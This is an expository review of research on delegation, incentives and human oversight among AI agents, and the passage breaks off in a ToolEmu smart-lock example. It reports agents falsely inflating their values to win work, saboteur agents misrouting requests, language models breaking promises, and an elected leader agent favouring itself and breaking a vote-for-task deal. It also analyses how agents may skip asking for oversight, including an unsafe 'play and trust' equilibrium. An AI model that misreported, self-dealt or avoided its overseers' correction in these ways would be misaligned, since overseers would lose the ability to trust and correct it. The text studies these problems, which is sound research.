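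In the third experiment, 100 agents routed messages through four kinds of random network. Each agent saw only its own neighbourhood, and IC-Q reached 100% accuracy. Each message carried its destination, so the agents lost no relevant information at the interface.

In the last experiment, six agents acted as parts of a simple computer processor and had to bring its memory into a target state. They learned both which actions to take and which agent to pass control to, a case the proof doesn't cover. They succeeded on about 80% of targets they hadn't seen, even when they trained on only 20% of the range of numbers.

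### When nobody knows where the work should go

Routing is much harder when the destination is unknown. *DecArena* (Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues, 2026) spreads more than 100,000 artificial tools over a network of language-model agents. Each task names the tools it needs, but only the agent that owns a tool can run it, and each agent knows only its own tools and its neighbours. A request may therefore have to pass through several agents to reach an owner. Some tasks also use the output of one tool as the input to another.

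A version of Q-routing solved 5.0% of these tasks. It keeps a score for each combination of tool and neighbour, which probably helps little when a request concerns a tool the agent has never looked for. Forwarding every request to all neighbours solved 40.6%, but required many more messages. The best method, GraphHarness, solved 53.7%. Its agents first exchange information with their neighbours during practice tasks, and a language model then uses this information and later experience to choose where to forward each request. GraphHarness solved 33.8% with the practice alone and 20.6% with learning from experience alone.

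Finding the owner was just one of the difficulties. Even when Cheng and colleagues told the first agent who owned each tool and gave it the shortest route, the agents solved only 33.6% of the tasks. The agents along the route didn't have this information and made their own decisions.

### When the agents themselves keep changing

The proof for IC-Q assumes, as UCRL2-MC does, that each agent's own behaviour stays fixed. If the tester instead learns to find more bugs, the coder may stop choosing it before discovering the improvement.

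*Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to act and to compete for control at the same time. It uses an auction based on *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026). Before each turn, every agent bids a number from 0 to 1, and the highest bidder acts. A bid works as a request for control, which IC-Q's agents can't make.

The winner passes a share of its credit, equal to its bid, back to the agent that acted before it. Suppose the last agent wins with a bid of 0.8 and earns a reward of 10. It keeps 2 and passes back 8. If the previous agent bid 0.5 and earned no reward directly, it keeps 4 of those 8. A higher bid makes an agent more likely to act but leaves it with a smaller share of the credit.

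Xu and colleagues teach the agents when to bid by returning to an earlier turn, lowering the winner's bid so that the runner-up acts, and running the task to the end. They then train the original winner to prefer whichever bid led to the better result.

In a Minecraft test, one agent gathered wood, one mined and one crafted as they worked towards an iron pickaxe. The team trained with the auction earned an average reward of 41.5 over 32 worlds. When the agents kept their trained actions but passed control differently, they earned 23.8 by taking turns in a fixed order, 20.9 with *AgentNet*'s method and 25.4 with the best alternative. These comparisons are biased towards the auction because the agents had learned their actions while using it. But a team trained with fixed turns from the beginning reached only about 15, so familiarity doesn't fully explain the auction's advantage.

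The trained bids alone raised the reward from 15.4 before this training to 21.5, and the trained actions alone raised it to 27.2. The wood gatherer's share of turns late in the task fell from about 80% to 45% as the miner became more useful. No agent directs the others in this system, but its training requires someone who can restore an earlier state of the whole task and replay it, which would be hard for companies that keep their agents' states private.

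### When a successor reports a false value

IC-Q also relies on every successor reporting its value honestly and in the same units. In the earlier example, the tester's true value was 5, which gave the coder a target of 5.645. If a second tester's true value is 6, the coder's target for passing work to it is 6.374, so the coder should prefer it. But if the first tester falsely reports 8, its target rises to 7.832 and it gets the work. A company that earns a fee for each task its tester handles has an obvious reason to overstate the tester's value.

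The coder wouldn't discover the error with more training, because its target includes the reward from its own turn and the number it receives, but never the result of the tester's work. In ordinary Q-learning, the agent itself continues to the next state and corrects its estimate there. Here, the tester has to make that correction. The coder also passes the error on. The false report raises the coder's best estimate by about 1.46 above the 6.374 it would have with an honest report. If the agent before it had a turn of one step, that agent's target rises by about 1.31.

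Huang and colleagues' system also relies on honest reports, since an agent can attract work by understating its backlog or exaggerating its success rate. Cheng and colleagues tested a different kind of sabotage, in which agents forwarded requests to the least promising neighbour. One such agent reduced GraphHarness's success rate from 53.7% to 22.5%, and three reduced it to 3.2%.

The coder could compare the values a tester reports with the final results of many tasks, but only if the companies share an outcome they can all verify, such as whether the repair passes an agreed set of tests. Even then, a single bad result is weak evidence that the tester is dishonest, because a later agent may have caused it, and an honest tester that is still learning will also report wrong values.

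## Does it matter who may delegate to whom, and what the other gets for accepting?

In IC-Q, any agent can pass work to any other, and the successor has to take it. Organisations usually restrict who may give work to whom, and an agent that takes on a burdensome task may want something in return. In *History Matters*, Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026) compare two delegation structures, then ask whether memory of past help, or payment, could make an agent willing to accept such tasks.

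### A chain of command and a free graph

In the main experiment, three language models share the work of solving school mathematics problems. Nemotron 3 Ultra, the strongest and most expensive, solved about 97% of a set of test problems when working alone. Llama 3.2 3B, in the middle on both strength and expense, solved about 85%, and Llama 3.2 1B, the weakest and cheapest, solved about 54%.

In the chain, every problem starts with the strongest model. It can answer or pass the problem to the middle model, which can answer or pass it to the weakest. This gives three possible routes, and exactly one model answers in each attempt.

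In the free graph, each of the three models can answer a problem or pass it to either of the other two, and several models can answer at once. There are seven ways to choose which models receive the problem first and three options for each model, so there are 7 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 189 joint choices. An attempt succeeds if any answer is right.

An episode consists of 32 problems, with up to three attempts at each. The return is the number of problems solved, minus the number still unsolved after three attempts, minus 100 times the cost in dollars, which includes a 5% fee for each handover. For example, the best coordinator solved 98.6% of problems at $0.024 per episode, for a return of 31.55 − 0.45 − 2.40 = 28.70.

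| Structure | Return | Problems solved | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, after training | 28.70 | 98.6% | $0.024 |
| Chain, last 100 training episodes | 27.56 | 98.2% | $0.033 |
| Free graph, last 100 training episodes | 25.20 | 96.1% | $0.043 |
| Strongest model only, under the chain's rules | 23.90 | 97.1% | $0.063 |
| Strongest model only, under the graph's rules | 23.31 | 97.1% | $0.068 |

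Both structures did better than never delegating. Lu and colleagues compare the graph's 25.20 with the chain's 28.70, but the graph's figure comes from a coordinator that was still learning and making some choices at random. At the same stage of training, the chain led by 2.4 points instead of 3.5.

### Why the chain did better

The free graph can do almost everything the chain can, because the coordinator can give a problem directly to any one model to answer. The fees differ slightly, but the two rows for the strongest model suggest that this lowers the graph's result by at most about 0.6 points. The graph therefore allowed a policy nearly as good as the chain's, but the coordinator hadn't found it.

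The graph coordinator had far more to learn than the chain coordinator. Each trained on 32,000 problems, which, if spread evenly, is more than 10,000 for each of the chain's three routes but only about 170 for each of the graph's 189 joint choices. The graph coordinator used the weakest model more often and sometimes paid several models to answer the same problem. Restricting delegation to a chain probably helped by making the learning problem smaller, and longer training might reduce the chain's advantage.

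We also learn little from the experiment about agents that choose to delegate. Lu and colleagues trained a central coordinator, a neural network that learns by Q-learning, to make every choice for three models whose behaviour was fixed, so the models never decided whether to hand over a problem or accept one.

The prices were invented too. At the end of training, the chain's lead over never delegating was 3.7 points, of which 3.0 came from lower costs, so different prices could make delegation much more or much less attractive.

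The rest of the lead depends on known answers. Before training, Lu and colleagues stored each model's answer to every problem and had Nemotron mark it against the official solution. The system allowed another attempt only after a wrong answer, so the coordinator could try a cheap model first and switch to a different one when the first was known to have failed. This is how the chain could solve more problems than its best member. The strongest model working alone gained nothing from extra attempts because it repeated its stored answer each time. In real use, there is usually no answer key to show when another model should try.

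### Authority without an answer key

Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, tested a hierarchy on work that is harder to check. Teams of language models wrote business reports on 43 laptops, each with one model as researcher, one as analyst, one as writer, one as critic and one as manager. The same models, in the same roles, wrote every report twice. In one version the manager could send work back for revision up to twice, and in the other it could only comment.

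The hierarchy used 51.5% more tokens than the flat team, and a panel of five language models rated its reports slightly less useful, at 4.62 out of 5 compared with 4.72. The writers' first drafts avoided vague language about equally well in both versions. When told to revise, the writer kept most of the text and added words such as "may" and "could". Two human raters had no clear preference, choosing the flat team's report in 21 of 39 cases, so the extra token use is better established than the loss of quality.

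Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's authority is useful when the manager can verify the work. This would fit the chain's success on problems with known answers, but they didn't vary how easily the manager could check a report.

Agents can also build a hierarchy by themselves. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave identical agents different parts of the facts needed for a decision. Each agent could read one message or give its reading allowance to another agent. Some agents collected enough allowances to read everything, and the group's accuracy rose by 18 percentage points. When the researchers wrote this structure into the agents' instructions, the group needed less than half as many tokens to outperform independent agents with the same budget, even if those agents got credit whenever any one of them was right. Letting agents delegate freely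 may therefore be a good way to discover a structure that can then be written into their instructions to save tokens.

Models that are free to delegate don't always do it well. In *DecisionBench* (2026), which lets models delegate parts of long tasks to one another, performance was 15 to 31 percentage points below what perfect delegation of single steps would have achieved. The models also tended to favour others from their own vendor.

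### Remembering past help

The models in the mathematics experiment had no interests of their own. Lu and colleagues use a small example to show how an agent with its own interests might be persuaded to help.

Agent A acts first and can help agent B, which lowers A's reward by 0.1 and raises B's by 1. In the second and last step, B can raise A's reward by 9 without lowering its own. B also receives either 0 or 10 in that step, with equal probability and regardless of the agents' actions, which adds 5 to its expected total.

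Policies in a Markov game usually depend only on the current state. Here the state in the second step doesn't show whether A helped, so B can't make its help conditional on A's, and A has no reason to give up the 0.1. If B can remember the first step, it can withhold help unless A helped first.

| B's policy in the last step | A's best response | A's expected total | B's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
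| Never help | Don't help | 0 | 5 |
| Always help | Don't help | 9 | 5 |
| Help only if A helped | Help | 8.9 | 6 |

All three rows are Nash equilibria, because B loses nothing by helping or by refusing. Memory therefore makes mutual help possible without guaranteeing it. Memory also mainly benefits B, since A would do slightly better if B always helped.

Lu and colleagues give an algorithm that finds such equilibria by working backwards from the last step, but the number of policies it has to consider grows very quickly. Even in this example, the first step can end in eight ways (four combinations of actions times two possible next states), and each allows four equilibrium pairs of actions in the second step, so there are 4⁸ = 65,536 plans for the second step alone.

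### When repaying has a cost

The equilibrium with mutual help depends on B being exactly indifferent between repaying A and not repaying. Suppose helping lowers B's payoff by 0.01. B's chance to repay comes at the last step, so it would gain nothing by repaying A and wouldn't do it. A can foresee this and won't help either. A then gets 0 instead of 8.9, and B gets 5 instead of 5.99.

A small benefit from helping would also undermine the arrangement. If B gained 0.01 by helping A, it would do so whether or not A had helped first. B's threat to refuse would therefore not be credible, and A would save 0.1 by not helping.

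Taking on another agent's work nearly always uses some resource, if only computation. Repeating the example a known number of times doesn't give A a reason to help. B won't reciprocate in the final round, so A won't help in that round. B then loses nothing by refusing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Repaying can be worthwhile for B if the relationship is open-ended. Suppose repaying reduces B's payoff by 0.1, there is a 50% chance of another round after each one, and A stops helping for good if B ever fails to repay. Each further round is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 to B, and B can expect one more on average, so refusing to repay saves B 0.1 but loses it 0.9 in expectation. With these payoffs, repaying is worthwhile whenever the chance of another round is at least 10%. But A has to recognise B when they meet again, which may be impossible if B is a program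 that someone starts for one task and then deletes.

### Money that obliges the recipient

Lu and colleagues propose money as a simpler record of past help. An agent's balance rises when it helps and falls when it buys help, so the agents don't have to remember the whole history. The money is separate from the rewards the agents try to maximise.

They tested this with two agents that learned separately by Q-learning. The agents took turns over 20 steps, and the agent whose turn it was could lose 1 to give the other 100. After 5,000 episodes without money, both had learned never to help, and each earned 0. With money, each agent started with one unit and could offer it on the other's turn. Both learned to pay every time, and each received help ten times and gave it ten times, earning 10 × 100 − 10 × 1 = 990.

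However, the contract obliges an agent to help once the other has paid it, so the agent that loses by helping has no choice. Only the paying agent decides, and it gains 100 by giving up a unit that has no direct value. Both agents could also earn 990 if each could order the other to help. The result therefore shows what an enforceable claim on another agent can achieve, but not that payment makes an agent willing to accept work.

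If the agents could refuse to work for payment, money would be worth having only if it bought help later. Money earned in the last step can't buy anything, so an agent that planned ahead would refuse to work for it. Money earned in the step before would then be worthless too, and so on back to the first step, so the arrangement would fail just as it does without money.

### Trading actions and keeping promises

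In the earlier action market that Schmid and others introduced in 2018, an agent chooses its own action and can also name an action it wants from another agent. The second agent doesn't have to take that action, but if it does, the system automatically transfers a fixed amount of reward from the first agent to the second.

*Stochastic Market Games* (Schmid, Belzner and colleagues, 2022) tested this market in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Q-learning agents usually learned to defect without the market and to cooperate with it. This worked only when the price was negative, which meant that the agent that took the named action had to pay, so each agent could in effect fine the other for defecting. Markets also raised total reward in simulated factories and refineries with up to 16 agents.

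*Decentralized scheduling through an adaptive, trading-based multi-agent system* (Kölle, Rietdorf and Schmid, 2022) points out a weakness in the market, which is that agents had to guess whether a payment was on offer. A buyer could learn to stop offering payment while the seller still helped out of habit, and the seller would eventually stop helping. In the paper's own system, agents therefore see an offer before accepting it. They traded the right to use processor cores, and urgent jobs finished sooner as a result. When agents set their own prices to keep as much of the gain as possible, access cost more if there were fewer cores.

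In theory, agents can solve the problem with contracts that are voluntary to enter but binding afterwards. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, proved that when self-interested agents can use such contracts to transfer reward, they achieve the highest total reward in every equilibrium where they act rationally at each step. The proof assumes that every agent can observe the full state and that the range of possible contracts is wide enough.

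Language models often break promises that nobody enforces. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models cross a board of coloured squares. Each player had chips for only one colour and could promise to pay for the other's later moves. Averaged over six models, players failed to keep 32% of these promises, in some cases because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3 30B. Contracts that a program carried out automatically raised joint reward from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

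On boards where one player could finish alone, these contracts raised the weaker player's reward by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's. An agent that doesn't need help may therefore have little reason to sign.

A contract must also specify what the payment depends on. An agent that earns a fixed rate per token has an incentive to use more tokens than the task needs. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) analyses contracts in which the agent chooses its own model and token budget and instead receives a share of the value it produces. Suppose a strong model would produce work worth 9 and cost 2, while a cheaper model would produce work worth 6 and cost 0.5. The agent prefers the strong model only if its share of the extra 3 in value exceeds the extra cost of 1.5, which requires a share above 50%.

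The client would then keep less than 4.5. If it instead offered a share of just over 8%, enough to cover the cheap model's cost, it would keep about 5.5. The client therefore prefers the cheap model, even though the strong model creates more value after costs (7 compared with 5.5). In simulations calibrated on mathematics and general-knowledge tasks, clients and agents that learned by trial and error settled close to the terms the theory predicted.

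### Electing the agent that assigns the work

Control over who gets work can be worth competing for. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) simulated 12 worlds, each with six initially identical agents based on a GPT or a DeepSeek model. The agents lost energy every day and with every call to their model, and dropped out when they had none left. They could earn more only by solving the three cybersecurity tasks available each day. They could also talk, give each other energy and elect a leader.

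In half of the worlds, the leader decided who got the tasks. In the other half, the agents held the same elections, but the system assigned the tasks at random, so the leader had only nominal authority. The next table shows how much each measure changed when the authority was real. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has the same amount.

| Measure | GPT | DeepSeek | Average |
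|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of tasks received | +0.015 | +0.025 | +0.020 |
| Gini coefficient of energy | +0.230 | +0.069 | +0.149 |
| Leader's self-assignment | +0.43 | +0.15 | +0.29 |
| Days with tasks left unassigned | −3.3 | −2.0 | −2.7 |
| Longest time an agent went without a task, in days | −1.3 | −1.7 | −1.5 |

Real leaders favoured themselves, but they also left fewer tasks unassigned and excluded others for shorter periods. The main measure, the average of the two Gini coefficients, rose by 0.085. Of the 400 possible ways to divide the worlds between the two conditions, 10 would have produced a difference at least as large (*p* = 0.025). That just meets the threshold the researchers had registered, and six worlds per condition is a small sample.

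Inequality in the number of tasks hardly rose, so most of the increase came from energy. Leaders may have kept the more valuable tasks, but differences in who solved their tasks and who dropped out could also have contributed.

Agents promised tasks to one another ten times in the worlds with real leaders and never in those with nominal ones. They kept four of the ten promises. Three times, an agent traded its vote for a task. In one election, a candidate promised a supporter one of the three tasks, won, and gave all three to others. It later admitted breaking its promise.

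In four further worlds, running out of energy had no consequences. Agents transferred energy only once, compared with 41 times in matching worlds where energy mattered, but they promised each other tasks 36 times. All of them survived to the end, which gave them more elections in which to make promises. Still, they competed for control over the work even though they didn't need its rewards to survive.

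### Authority that may only shrink

These leaders could hand out only the day's tasks, but agents on real computer systems may also pass on permissions. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes a rule called attenuation, which requires authority to narrow at each step of a chain. If a user lets agent A edit proposals but not budgets, A can let agent B read the proposals but can't give it access to the budgets. B then can't let a third agent edit anything.

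A user in Ibrahim and Li's system keeps access after delegating it, unlike the former owner of a variable in DCL-PC. An agent can open a file only if it is working in an area that covers the file and a chain of delegations connects it to a user who may open the file. If the user's delegation expires, every agent that depended on it loses access.

A system can also limit how many times agents pass authority on. A limit of zero forbids it, and a limit of one allows a single further delegation. Ibrahim and Li let the designers of each system define when one permission is narrower than another, because this isn't always obvious. For example, permission to read a thousand medical records isn't obviously narrower or wider than permission to edit one.

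Attenuation doesn't prevent one agent from combining permissions received from different sources. For example, the holders of the two backup keys could still give both to the same agent.

The rule also complicates yielding to an expert. A cheap coding model that can only read a database can't authorise a stronger model to repair it, so someone with write access has to authorise the stronger model separately.

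## What happens when asking for oversight and giving it are decided at the same time?

Attenuation limits the authority an agent can pass on, but an agent with permission to act still has to choose whether to check with someone first. Checking is worthwhile only if the other party knows something useful and is paying attention. In the simplest model, the agent moves first and the other party always responds.

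### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can take an action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for a person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits and the person knows whether the action is good, the person allows a good action and stops a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The gain of 4 is the expected harm that the person prevents.

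Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person chooses rationally, and that it is better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. Even a robot that is 99% sure the action is good gains by waiting, though only by 0.1.

Waiting helps the robot only if the person's choice depends on whether the action is good. If the switch turned the robot off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, so the robot should wait only if *e* is below 0.4. For a robot that is 95% sure the action is good, the limit is 0.05. With equal stakes, the robot should wait only if the person errs less often than the robot would by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't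 offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

A designer could give the robot a stronger incentive to wait by making it less sure of what the person wants. But when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the robot more uncertain than the evidence justified, it became less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

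### When the overseer doesn't know everything

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows at least as much as the robot. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They show that the robot is sometimes better off not deferring, even when the person is perfectly rational and both share the same payoff.

In one of their examples, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

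| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person learns nothing about the code. Running the code is then worth an average of −1 on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so the person allows it only on version 2.0. The average payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without waiting and waits only when it has modern code, which gives (3 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Legacy code does little harm, and when the assistant waits, the person can infer that the code is modern.

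If the assistant could also tell the person which code it had, the person could make every decision correctly, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues proved more generally that a party that knows everything the other knows can decide alone without any loss, even if it doesn't know everything about the situation.

Between these extremes, giving the person better information can make the assistant defer less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant should always wait if the person sees only the first digit. If the person sees the full version number, the assistant should run one type of code without asking. The average payoff then rises from 1 to 1.33, even though the person makes fewer decisions. More communication can also reduce deferring. In another example, giving the assistant one more possible message to send changes its best policy from always waiting to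 almost never waiting.

Garber and colleagues argue that these policies are worth worrying about even though they earn the highest possible payoff, because a payoff function may not capture everything a person wants. An agent that maximises it may then avoid a correction the person would have liked to make. Their model covers a single decision and has no penalty for using the person's attention.

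### Asking and overseeing as separate moves

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a sequence of decisions and includes a penalty for using attention. At each step, a pretrained agent proposes an action using a fixed policy. A control layer around the agent chooses either to play (go ahead) or to ask. At the same time, the overseer chooses either to trust or to oversee.

| | Overseer trusts | Overseer oversees |
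|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | Proposed action | Proposed action |
| Agent asks | Proposed action | Overseer keeps the action, replaces it or shuts the agent down |

Control passes to the overseer only if the agent asks and the overseer chooses to oversee. The overseer can't stop an agent that acts without asking, and if the agent asks but the overseer trusts it, the agent carries out its own proposal. Overman and Bayati rule out forced intervention to isolate the agent's own incentive to defer. They make the moves simultaneous because a person can't monitor every decision in real time. The off-switch game is the special case with one decision, where the overseer always oversees and can only approve the action or shut the agent down.

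### What a potential game is

The main results concern Markov potential games, which are Markov games where a single function, the potential, reflects every player's incentive to change its policy. If one player changes its policy and the others keep theirs, that player's value and the potential change by the same amount.

The two robots at the doorway are a one-step example. The potential is 2 if exactly one robot goes, 0 if both give way and −4 if both go. Each robot's payoff equals the potential, minus 1 if the other robot goes. If the right robot gives way and the left one switches from giving way to going, the left robot's payoff and the potential both rise from 0 to 2. If the right robot then switches to going too, its payoff falls from 1 to −5 and the potential falls from 2 to −4, so both fall by 6.

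Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, showed that values in these games always divide in this way:

player's value = potential + a term that depends only on the other players' policies

If all players receive the same reward, the potential is their common value and the extra terms are zero. Otherwise, it can be hard to tell whether a game has a potential, because actions also affect which states come next. Leonardos and colleagues constructed games with no potential even though each state has one on its own, and games with a potential even though some states are purely competitive.

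### The local alignment theorem

Overman and Bayati proved that in an oversight game with a potential, under one further assumption, the agent can't benefit while harming the overseer by switching from asking to playing in one state if nothing else changes.

1. The agent's value changes by exactly as much as the potential, because its extra term depends only on the overseer's policy.
2. The overseer's value changes by the change in the potential plus the change in the overseer's extra term.
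3. If the agent's value doesn't fall, the potential doesn't fall either. So if the overseer's extra term doesn't fall, the overseer's value can't fall.

The condition in the last step, called the "ask-burden" assumption, excludes overseers who benefit from being asked in a way that the potential doesn't reflect, such as a consultant who earns 3 for every question. If the agent switched to playing and this raised the potential by 1, the agent would gain 1 but the consultant would lose 2.

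Shared rewards satisfy the assumption, but they also make the theorem trivial, since the players always gain and lose together. Overman and Bayati also propose a "strict shutdown" arrangement for players with different rewards. The overseer can only approve or shut down, every question reduces the overseer's reward, and the overseer values the agent's proposals at least as highly as the agent does. But their proof assumes that the game has a potential. In a game with a potential, if the players change their moves one at a time, passing through all four outcomes and back to the first, the gains and losses of whoever moves at each step must add up to zero. In a one-step version of strict shutdown, this happens only if both players value the proposal equally. The arrangement therefore allows less difference between the players than it seems to.

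A weaker guarantee holds when the players' interests differ slightly. Suppose each player's reward is a shared part plus a private part of at most κ per step. If the agent benefits from switching to playing, the switch can lower the overseer's value by at most 4κ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the loss is up to 4 when κ = 0.01 and up to 200 when κ = 0.5, so the bound is of little use if the players' aims really conflict.

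The theorem also assumes that the overseer's policy stays fixed. If the overseer always trusts, an unsafe action happens whether or not the agent asks first. Playing then benefits both players under a shared reward because it avoids the penalty for asking.

### Two equilibria at an unsafe step

In Overman and Bayati's first experiment, both players lose 50 for each unsafe action, 0.1 each time the agent asks and 0.1 each time the overseer oversees. Suppose that at some step the proposed action is certain to be unsafe and oversight is certain to prevent it. Leaving out later steps, both players receive:

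| | Overseer trusts | Overseer oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Asking and overseeing is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who deviates alone gets −50.1 instead of −0.2. Playing and trusting is also an equilibrium, because a player who deviates alone loses 0.1 without preventing anything.

Overman and Bayati don't discuss this second equilibrium, and their guarantees don't exclude it. One of their results is that, in the pair of policies with the lowest oversight cost among those that never lead to an unsafe action, neither player can reduce the cost alone while staying safe. This is close to true by definition, and it doesn't cover pairs that are already unsafe.

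If the penalty for violations is large enough, the best joint policy overall is safe. With the costs above and a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 50 is enough if every unsafe policy has more than a 40% chance of causing a violation. This condition fails if players can randomise freely, because an agent could play at an unsafe step just one time in a million. The condition can hold among policies that don't randomise, and a game with shared rewards always has a best joint policy of that kind.

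The players don't necessarily learn the best joint policy, though. In the experiments, each player uses policy gradient, a method that adjusts the probabilities of its actions to raise its own expected reward. Leonardos and colleagues proved that if all players do this independently in a Markov potential game, they reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, but they also note that the equilibria can differ in value. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the players learning to play and trust at an unsafe step.

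### Why learning from even odds finds the safe outcome

If the overseer oversees with probability *q*, asking prevents an expected loss of 50*q* but lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1, so the agent gains by asking if *q* is above 0.002. Likewise, the overseer gains by overseeing if the agent asks with a probability above 0.002. If both players start at even odds, each gains 24.9 on average by asking or overseeing, so both learn to do it more often, which further increases the gain for each.

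The threshold is higher when harm is less likely. If the proposed action has a probability *r* of causing a violation, asking pays when *q* is above 0.1 / (50*r*):

| Chance of a violation | Asking pays if the overseer oversees more than | Where learning leads from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2% of the time | Ask and oversee |
| 10% | 2% | Ask and oversee |
| 1% | 20% | Ask and oversee |
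| 0.4% | 50% | No clear direction |
| 0.3% | 67% | Play and trust |

At a 0.4% chance of a violation, the expected harm is 0.2, which equals the combined cost of asking and overseeing. When the two costs are equal, learning that starts from even odds therefore leads to whichever outcome is better for both players, at least in a single step.

Real agents and their users may not start with a 50% chance of intervening. Suppose a company has trained an agent to work alone and its user usually trusts it, so the agent asks for oversight 1% of the time and the user oversees 1% of the time. At a step with a 1% chance of a violation, the agent would gain from asking only if the user oversaw more than 20% of the time. Both would therefore learn to intervene even less, although the expected harm (0.5) is greater than the burden of asking and overseeing (0.2).

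Learning can also be very slow even when it is going in the right direction. At a step that is certain to be unsafe, two players who each intervene 1% of the time are above the 0.2% threshold, but they intervene together only once in 10,000 visits. The experiments also use softmax policies, which turn a score for each action into a probability, and the size of an update to such a policy depends on how often the player already takes each action. The expected update when both players intervene 1% of the time is about 1,600 times smaller than when both intervene half the time.

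Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play*, analysed this problem for Markov potential games. They proved that softmax learners reach an equilibrium under certain conditions, but how long this takes depends on the path they follow and can be arbitrarily long. In a small game with identical rewards, one version of the method stalled for about 300 rounds even though it started from equal probabilities. Adding a penalty for making any action very unlikely removed this dependence on the path. Overman and Bayati's first experiment includes a small reward for randomness, which also discourages players from settling on one action too early.

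In other games, the outcome depends much more on where learning starts. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, and a hunter who tries alone gets less than one who doesn't try. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary policy gradient led to cooperation from only 27.0% of starting points. This rose to 42.6% when each player also took account of how its policy would affect what the other learned. With the oversight game's payoffs, by contrast, nearly every starting point leads to the safe outcome when a step is certain to be unsafe, because a player who tries to cooperate alone loses only 0.1, while successful cooperation avoids a loss of almost 50.

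Occasional mistakes can help players escape a bad equilibrium. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes log-linear learning, in which players usually choose the better action but sometimes a worse one. In one-step potential games, this in the long run favours the outcome with the highest potential. At the unsafe step, that outcome is the one in which one player asks for oversight and the other gives it.

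Letting the overseer see a request before choosing might be simpler. An overseer who receives a request at the unsafe step gets −0.2 by overseeing and −50.1 by trusting, so a rational one would oversee, and an agent that expects this would ask. Many real systems notify the user when an agent asks for approval. In those systems, problems are more likely to arise because the user is away or approves without looking than because the two players have to guess each other's moves.

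### A path through lava

The first experiment uses a grid of 10 by 12 squares. Overman and Bayati trained an agent to reach a goal along dirt paths, then put lava in three places on those paths without retraining it. The agent's usual route crosses all three. When the agent asks and the overseer oversees, the system replaces the proposed move with a random one that doesn't enter the lava. The overseer can detect lava but has no information about the way to the goal.

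Both players started by intervening about half the time. Over 5,000 rounds of training, they learned to intervene mainly near the lava, and the intervention rate settled at 28.2%. The violation rate was about 15% at first and fell to zero within 2,500 rounds. The agent still reached the goal, even though some of the random corrections sent it the wrong way. In one run, it asked for oversight several steps before the lava, because a move onto the grass at that point opened a safe route.

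Overman and Bayati then gave the players different penalties, 0.05 to the agent alone for asking and 0.5 to the overseer alone for overseeing. The players again learned to avoid all violations, but the agent asked in about 40% of steps and the overseer oversaw in only about 32%, so the agent was sometimes penalised for asking without getting oversight.

At a single step, the game still has an exact potential with these private costs. Over many steps it doesn't, because the agent's choices affect how often the overseer later reaches places that need attention. Here κ is 0.5, so under the weaker guarantee the overseer could lose up to 200, the equivalent of four violations, but the players did far better than that.

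### Two language models and a smart lock

The second experiment used 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a collection of scenarios in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email and payment services. In one task, the user is hosting a party from 8 PM and asks the assistant to give everyone on an emailed invitation access to a smart lock. The assistant could give the wrong people access, or never revoke the guests' access because the user gave no end time.

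Claude Opus 4.5 turned each scenario into a sequence of about ten possible steps, with at most two or three risky ones. Both players were copies of Qwen3-30B, a language model with about 30 billion parameters. One chose whether to play or ask, and the other acted as the human and chose whether to trust or oversee. The researchers trained each copy separately on 114 tasks with a shared reward, then tested the pair on the other 30. Asking and overseeing each had a penalty of 3.

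In the smart-lock task, an unsupervised mistake carries a penalty of 40. The chance of a mistake is 80% when the assistant picks the guests and 75% when it sets the duration. Oversight prevents both mistakes but has a 30% chance of stopping the task early.

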